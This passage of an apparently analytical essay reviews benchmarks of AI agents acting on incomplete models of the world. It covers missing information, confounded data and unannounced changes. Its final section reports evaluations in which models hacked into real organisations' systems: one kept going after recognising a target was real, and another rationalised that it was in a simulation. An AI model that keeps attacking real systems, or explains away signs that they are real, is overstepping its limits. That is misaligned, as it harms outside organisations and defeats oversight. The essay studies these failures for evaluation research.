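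If the operator rejected a plan, the agent could revise it twice. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections, because a rejection shows that something is wrong. The loss on the first plan therefore measures how well an agent finds out what is missing, and the improvement afterwards measures how well it revises. The first plan isn't a pure test of whether an agent notices that something is missing, since Tang and colleagues told the agents to ask before planning. The gap between the two loss columns is also not entirely a modelling loss, because an agent doesn't know which objects have hidden facts and the operator sends at most 15 messages, so even an agent that asks sensible questions could miss some.

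This test also covers only one of the two ways a variable can be relevant. The planning tasks contain facts that change the best plan, but none that an agent needs only to interpret its data. Severity is of this second kind. An agent that already knew the recovery rates would have zero regret from ignoring it, because A is best either way.

A test that checks only whether an agent finished its task may miss the effect of leaving information out. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five language models on 48 computer tasks with four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and context), for 20,160 runs in total. When they made the constraints on a task ambiguous or left them out, agents completed the task only 2.1 percentage points less often, but their compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

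However, Huang and colleagues counted violations of rules that the agents had never seen. Some of the resulting loss was unavoidable unless the agent had reason to ask, and nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. The experiment shows that agents often go ahead when the rules are unclear, but it didn't measure how often a better agent would have guessed the rules.

### Decisions from confounded data

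Other tests use misleading data, like the hospital's records. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) includes medical datasets with Simpson's paradox, and its scoring rules give no credit for relying on the totals without mentioning subgroups or confounding. Each of these datasets has only three yes-or-no variables, presumably including the confounder, so a model that fails is like the hospital agent that had a severity column and ignored it.

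In *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to collect the evidence itself. It learns that the output of a system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has dropped. It has about 25 controls and can run up to 15 experiments. In each one, it either measures 400 units as they currently run or adjusts some controls and measures a new batch. The researchers gave the controls realistic names but assigned their effects at random, so an agent can't rely on what it knows about real greenhouses. A recommended fix counts as working if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best fix the researchers could find. To succeed fully, the agent must also give a mostly correct account of the causes.

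OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded fully in 43% of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. Results varied a lot between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, succeeded in 43%, 22% and 31% of the same systems on three attempts.

One group of systems closely resembles the hospital, because the correlation in the existing data has the opposite sign to the true effect. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in 56% of these and GPT-6.1 Sol in 39%, with only 18 attempts each. Claude Opus 5.5 found one in 38% of a larger set of 60.

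Chen and colleagues also traced where each investigation stopped. In their first runs, the two GPT-6 models tested a control that mattered, and in the direction that helped, in almost 90% of systems. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 44%. But the GPT-6 models tried a complete working fix in only about half of the systems, mostly because they missed a second control or the right dose. Across all the models, agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, so little of the loss came from agents ignoring their own best result. Most of it came from how they chose and interpreted experiments.

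Some of that loss may have been unavoidable with 15 experiments. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with a simple script that ranks controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tests them. The script found working fixes in nearly as many systems as GPT-6 Astra, the best agent. An evaluator can use such a script to set a minimum for V_obs, because its result is achievable with the same budget. The comparison slightly favours the script, which kept all its data in memory while the agents had to rely on their own notes or reanalyse stored data. With the full conversation history, GPT-6 Astra's rate of full success rose from 41% in its first run to 56%.

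Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90%, among the best results, on a separate set of tasks in which the question named the causal effect or decision at issue, but it almost never repaired a failing system. Evaluators who pose the right causal question for an agent may therefore overestimate how well it would do alone. Even the repair tasks don't fully test whether agents would notice misleading correlations on their own, because agents are required to identify such correlations and so know from the start that there may be some.

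### Changes that nobody announces

A model can also become incomplete when the world changes. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took computer tasks that an agent had solved and changed something its method relied on. For example, if the agent had saved its work in a folder, they might make that folder read-only. Each changed task could still be solved another way. On one set of 140 tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, and the average for seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%.

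To separate noticing from revising, Singh and colleagues also ran a version in which they told the agent what had changed, but not what to do about it. They then calculated

share of the loss recovered = (success when told − success when not told) / (original success − success when not told)

For instance, if GPT-5.5 had solved 90% of the changed tasks after being told about the change, it would have recovered 15.5 of the 22.5 points it lost, or 69%. The remaining loss would reflect difficulty adapting to a change it knew about. Singh and colleagues report that telling the agents recovered a substantial share of the loss. They also found that agents often saw signs of the change without working out its cause, and that weaker agents kept repeating methods that had already failed.

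Two other studies help explain why agents overlook changes. *BlindToChange* (2026) pairs a direct question about a recent event with a request whose answer depends on that event. Leading agents almost always found the change when asked directly but often missed it when handling the request, in many cases because they never checked. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) examines faults in the tools that agents use. When a fault produced no error message, agents detected it 32 percentage points less often than other faults and missed it in 41% of trials. The hospital's agent would also see no error message, only fewer recoveries than it expected.

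*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests noticing and revising together. An agent has to discover a hidden rule that determines which of four actions suits each case, and it can try out cases of its own. Partway through, the rule changes without warning. One factor stops mattering, another takes its place, and the effect of a third is reversed. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol 61.9. They scored lower on identifying what had changed, at 63.7 and 47.6. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tried out the most cases but scored only 52.9 for its choices, so gathering more data wasn't enough. Letting agents keep a record of past cases raised scores by 9.4 points on average, and keeping the rule fixed raised them by 6.2.

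Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report the clearest failure to revise in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*. Their agent works with business software in which editing one field can change others, according to 25 rules the agent has to discover. They altered one rule, then added another, then removed a third, without telling the agent. They tested it with the language models Gemma-4-31B, Qwen-3.6-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

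With all three models, the agent corrected the altered rule and learned the new one, but never dropped the removed one, which had calculated an item's total from its quantity and unit price. After that rule was removed, the agent edited those fields 14 times across the models and found the total empty every time. It also read lists of active rules that no longer included the removed rule. An agent that started fresh at this point made better predictions because it had no old rule to discard.

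Mishra and colleagues blame the agent's procedure, which required it to explain unexpected changes but never to check whether expected changes had happened.

### An agent's estimate of its own competence

An evaluator can also ask an agent how well it expects to do. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, call a machine's answer its self-confidence and divide it into five factors:

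- Expected outcome: how likely the agent is, by its own model, to meet a target that the evaluator sets.
- Solver quality: how well it solves the problem that its model describes.
- Model and data validity: how well its model and data match the real situation.
- Alignment: how well its goal matches what the user wants.
- Experience: how it has performed on such tasks before.

They worked out ways to compute expected outcome and solver quality, and tested these methods on a simulated delivery robot. They discuss the other three as open problems.

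Suppose the hospital wants at least 60 of its next 100 patients to recover. According to its model, the agent has about a 99% chance of meeting this target with B, and it solves its small problem perfectly. If it reported only these two results, it would look highly competent, but its true chance of meeting the target is about 18%.

Now suppose it also knows that such records are misleading in three out of ten hospitals, and that B cures 70% of patients in the rest. If the misleading cases are all like ours, its chance of meeting the target is

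0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 18% ≈ 75%

The agent can give this more modest estimate without knowing what is missing. The evaluator can check it across many hospitals, since an agent that reports 75% should meet the target in about three-quarters of them. The three-in-ten figure still has to come from other hospitals.

### A test that reached real systems

Some tests have exposed omissions that the evaluators didn't intend. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Each model had to find secret information hidden on another machine. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and had set no limits on where to look. But the models were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic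 and the company that ran the test environments.

Such tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear evidence that a system was real. But stronger signs appeared later. One model had to register with outside services, and another found that the system it had entered belonged to an account with no connection to the exercise. The three models involved responded differently:

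- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 recognised early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, and never reconsidered.
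- An internal research model treated the systems as simulated for most of its run, then concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Mythos 5 did well on coherence because its actions fit its belief that nothing was real. Opus 4.7 was coherent if it believed that attacking the real company was allowed. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 assumed this, but describes the model's reasoning in only two of its four runs.

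All three models did badly when judged by their actual results. Their expected results depend on how often a model has internet access after being told it doesn't. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that led to these incidents, but its account doesn't show in how many of the other runs a model was in the same position.

The evidence at first supported Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation, because Anthropic had explicitly said so. That support weakened as signs accumulated that the system was real. The date was a poor reason to dismiss those signs, because a real system would also have shown 2026. Perhaps the model expected an earlier date, in which case its knowledge of the world was outdated in a second way.

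As for limited means, the models could have stopped without further information. Anthropic's account doesn't mention whether they could have asked anyone for help. It says that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour by going to the lengths it did, whatever it believed.

An agent can have good reason to stop even if it still thinks the target is probably simulated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that completing the exercise is worth 1 and attacking a real organisation is worth −100. If p is the probability that the target is real, going on is worthwhile only if

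(1 − p) − 100p > 0

so p must be below about 1%. An agent that is 99.9% sure it is in a simulation should go on. If it then sees a sign that is 20 times as likely with a real target as with a simulated one, p rises to about 2% and it should stop, though it remains 98% sure that nothing is real.

Before any signs appeared, the models could hardly have avoided the mistake, but Anthropic and its partner could have checked the connection. Once signs appeared, Mythos 5 noticed the problem but revised its beliefs only briefly. Opus 4.7 did revise its beliefs but carried on. That was a modelling loss if it wrongly thought it had permission, or an execution loss if stopping was the better choice under its own model.

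Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure in the models. It is judging its own products, although it was also discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. It warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison of the models. To make such a comparison, an evaluator could give each model the same false statement in a network that really was sealed, then add signs of a real target one at a time until the model stopped.
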